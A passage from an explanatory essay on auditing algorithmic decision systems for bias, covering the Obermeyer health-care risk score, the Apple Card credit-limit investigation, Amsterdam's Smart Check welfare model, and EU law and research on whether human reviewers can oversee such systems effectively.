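If an auditor replaced the pattern for "female" with the one for "male" and April's ranking stayed the same, her sex could still have affected the ranking in a way that the lens doesn't detect. The auditor should therefore also resubmit her file under a man's name.

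## What systems in use and the law have shown

Experimenters can plant a bias in a model and then see who finds it, but people who examine a system already in use don't know whether it is biased and often can't get the data they need to check. Investigators got unusually far in three cases: software that selects American patients for extra care, the credit card that Apple launched in 2019, and a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

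| | Health-care software | Apple Card | Amsterdam's Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted suspicion | Researchers had unusually complete data and looked for racial differences | Customers compared their credit limits with their spouses' | The city expected bias and tested for it before launch |
| What investigators examined | The inputs, the scores, what the scores predicted, and patients' later health | Lending data, company records, and the reasons for decisions about people who complained | The code, several versions of the model, and its mistakes in each group |
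| What that settled | The cause of the bias, and a way to reduce it | The regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination | The corrected model still treated groups unequally in live use, for reasons nobody has established |

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and nursing, and use commercial software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

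The software did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The scores predicted how much each patient would cost. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so software that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower costs, including practical difficulties in getting care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

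An auditor who tested the scores for calibration could have passed them. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and the figures were also close in the top 5 per cent. Like the labels on Hedden's coins, the scores were in a sense accurate, but they predicted cost rather than illness, which the programme was meant to address.

Explanations of individual scores would probably not have exposed the fault either. A feature attribution might have listed a patient's diagnoses, medicines and earlier bills, all of which help predict cost. A reviewer had to know what the score predicted and then compare the score with how ill patients were.

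The researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each ranked highest.

| What it predicted | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
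| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected group then accounted for about a quarter less of total cost. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might still prefer to predict cost, so the choice depends partly on the programme's purpose.

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the share of Black patients above that cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no predictor has in advance. The 46.5 per cent therefore measures the size of the disparity, and better software is unlikely to reach it.

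The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so the study also tested human oversight. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent wasn't statistically significant in their own test (p = 0.83), so the doctors may have corrected none of it. Administrative rules also affected enrolment,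 so the doctors weren't responsible for the whole shortfall.

### Credit limits that looked discriminatory

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had received a credit limit 20 times his wife's on Apple's new card, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions, and the entrepreneur complained that a customer service agent could not explain them.

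For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression analysis on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, read several thousand pages of records, and interviewed people who had complained. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

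For everyone who complained to the regulator, the bank could identify lawful reasons for its decision, such as credit scores, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because the mortgage was in only one name. The couples had accurate but incomplete information, which led them to suspect decisions that had another explanation. Background knowledge can therefore mislead a reviewer into rejecting an acceptable output, as well as accepting a bad one.

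The finding is hard to assess because the regulator published no regression results, not even the average difference between women and men, and did not explain how it identified applicants' sex. Its comparison may also miss one kind of unfairness. Suppose a bank grants $1,000 of credit per year of credit history, and men average six years and women five because couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name. Men then get $6,000 on average and women $5,000, but a regression that adjusts for credit history finds no difference. The regulator defines disparate impact as unequal outcomes from a neutral policy, but comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics can't detect the inequality in this example.

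Lenders may lawfully use credit history, so the New York State Department of Financial Services' conclusion could still be legally correct. The department also acknowledges that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when a lender obeys the law.

The regulator did criticise the bank's treatment of customers. Federal law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, and the bank made new customers wait six months before they could appeal. After the publicity, the bank dropped the waiting period, reviewed the two women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The regulator does not say what that second review found.

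### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city built Smart Check to take over that decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical tests, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article, gives the fullest history.

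Smart Check was unusually open to inspection. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed so people can see how it reaches its predictions. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and postal code. But a readable model can still treat groups unequally, so the city also counted the model's mistakes. These are the figures for the original version.

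| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share that it wrongly flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the last measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the others. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, known as the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that groups should bear this harm equally.

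Even if the model wrongly flagged the same share of each whole group, applicants who did not merit investigation could be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each whole group, it would flag about 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not.

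In tests on recent applications, the original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training examples. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had merited investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities, but it widened a gap that the city had not checked. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and now did so even more. The impossibility results do not prove that such trade-offs are inevitable, although Lighthouse Reports describes them as mathematically guaranteed.

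In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot.

The system probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had reversed.

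Chance may account for part of it. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is 22 per cent more. A gap that large would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, also a 22 per cent difference, chance would be unlikely to explain it. The investigators' judgment could also have distorted the figures. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have classed fewer of the flags on those applicants as wrong, and the model would have seemed biased against the Dutch.

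Stopping the pilot did not necessarily make the process fairer. The city had earlier measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To learn whether the model was worse, the city needed caseworkers and the model to judge the same applications independently. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced caseworkers during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications at the same time.

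*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, may explain the discrepancy. It describes a procedure in which employees checked applications after the model had labelled them. This provided human review, but it doesn't show what the employees would have decided without the model. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy among the system's advantages.

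### What the law requires reviewers to know

The European Union's AI Act would probably class a system like Smart Check as high-risk, as it does systems for hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, stay alert to relying on them too much, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority.

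Article 14 does not expressly entitle Herbert to know the considerations behind April's ranking. He could argue that he cannot interpret the ranking correctly without them, but under the article, what he must be able to do depends on the circumstances.

Article 86 gives April the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from an employer of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the employer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording may let the employer leave out why the system ranked her as it did. The employer could tell her only that the system ranked her fifth and that Herbert followed the ranking because the top three had managed larger teams.

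She would also have to wait. The duties for high-risk systems in hiring, credit and public benefits were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right in Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

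EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such customers are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the assessor actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the assessor claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

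Requiring the company to explain what it "actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. But the Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. As with the two scorers of job applicants, such a statement can be true without revealing a bias. To expose the bias, a court would have to ask which changes the company tested and why it reported only some of them.

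The right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. The Court had already made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Whether people can do what the law expects

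In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline workers.

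The loan experiment and the doctors' record in the health-care programme support the first part of his argument. He proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

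Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. (The group includes Baum, Biewer and Langer, so it is not independent of the work on Herbert's case and the admissions monitor.) They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if he meets four conditions:

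- Causal power: he can change what the system does or what follows from its output.
- Epistemic access: he knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
- Self-control: he can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: he wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

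On their account, a reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what he does but may still be ineffective. A racist reviewer could use all three to overrule high rankings of people of colour. A conflict of roles is a less obvious threat to good intentions. If Herbert's company judges him on hiring the best candidates and also asks him to prevent unfairness, he may hesitate to invite someone the system ranks lower. He may also hesitate if he has to write a report after every override.

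The conditions help identify what went wrong in a particular case. The doctors could put patients forward for the programme, but if they didn't know that the scores predicted cost, they lacked epistemic access. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm, so it lacked causal power.

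This doesn't refute Green, because the definition of epistemic access requires sufficient knowledge, and the dispute is over whether a reviewer can get that knowledge about fairness. Sterz and colleagues do not measure how often real reviewers meet their conditions, but an employer could check a particular reviewer's job against those conditions. The results would be the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm.

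Amsterdam partly followed his proposal by testing its model and stopping when the results were poor, but it did not get the public approval he recommends. An advisory council that included benefit recipients called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, and elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The Ofqual example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not in itself improve decisions, and should not be a way to deflect accountability for them. It counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. A well-informed and well-meaning reviewer could fail this test, and an organisation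 can find out only by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer.

The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It cites police officers in Durham, who frequently followed a tool's predictions of whether suspects would reoffend. That is weak evidence of undue reliance, because officers would also have followed predictions they had good reason to accept. An experiment with 27 radiologists is more convincing, because their accuracy in reading mammograms fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

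### What the cases cannot show

Nobody can estimate from these cases how common unfair systems are, because each came to light in unusual circumstances. Obermeyer and colleagues had a commercial product's inputs, scores and outcomes, which outsiders rarely get. The entrepreneur's complaint drew wide attention, and Amsterdam complied immediately with a request for its records. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The published cases could make unfairness look rarer than it is, because organisations that don't test have no bias figures to publish, or more common, because systems that pass their tests seldom make the news.

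Complaints are also a poor guide. The people who complained about the Apple Card generally had good access to credit elsewhere, and many noticed the difference because they could compare their offers with a spouse's. Black patients whom the software ranked too low had no similar way to find out.

Important comparisons are also missing. The study of the health-care software found an 84 per cent improvement in its scores but did not test whether patients became healthier as a result. New York's regulator compared women and men who applied for one card, but did not report whether human lenders would have treated them more equally. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so the city ran their tests itself and gave them the totals. When the city repeated parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results.

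No one in the three cases gave the system's reasons to some reviewers and withheld them from others, so the cases can't show whether doctors, bank staff or caseworkers would have made fairer decisions if they had known those reasons.
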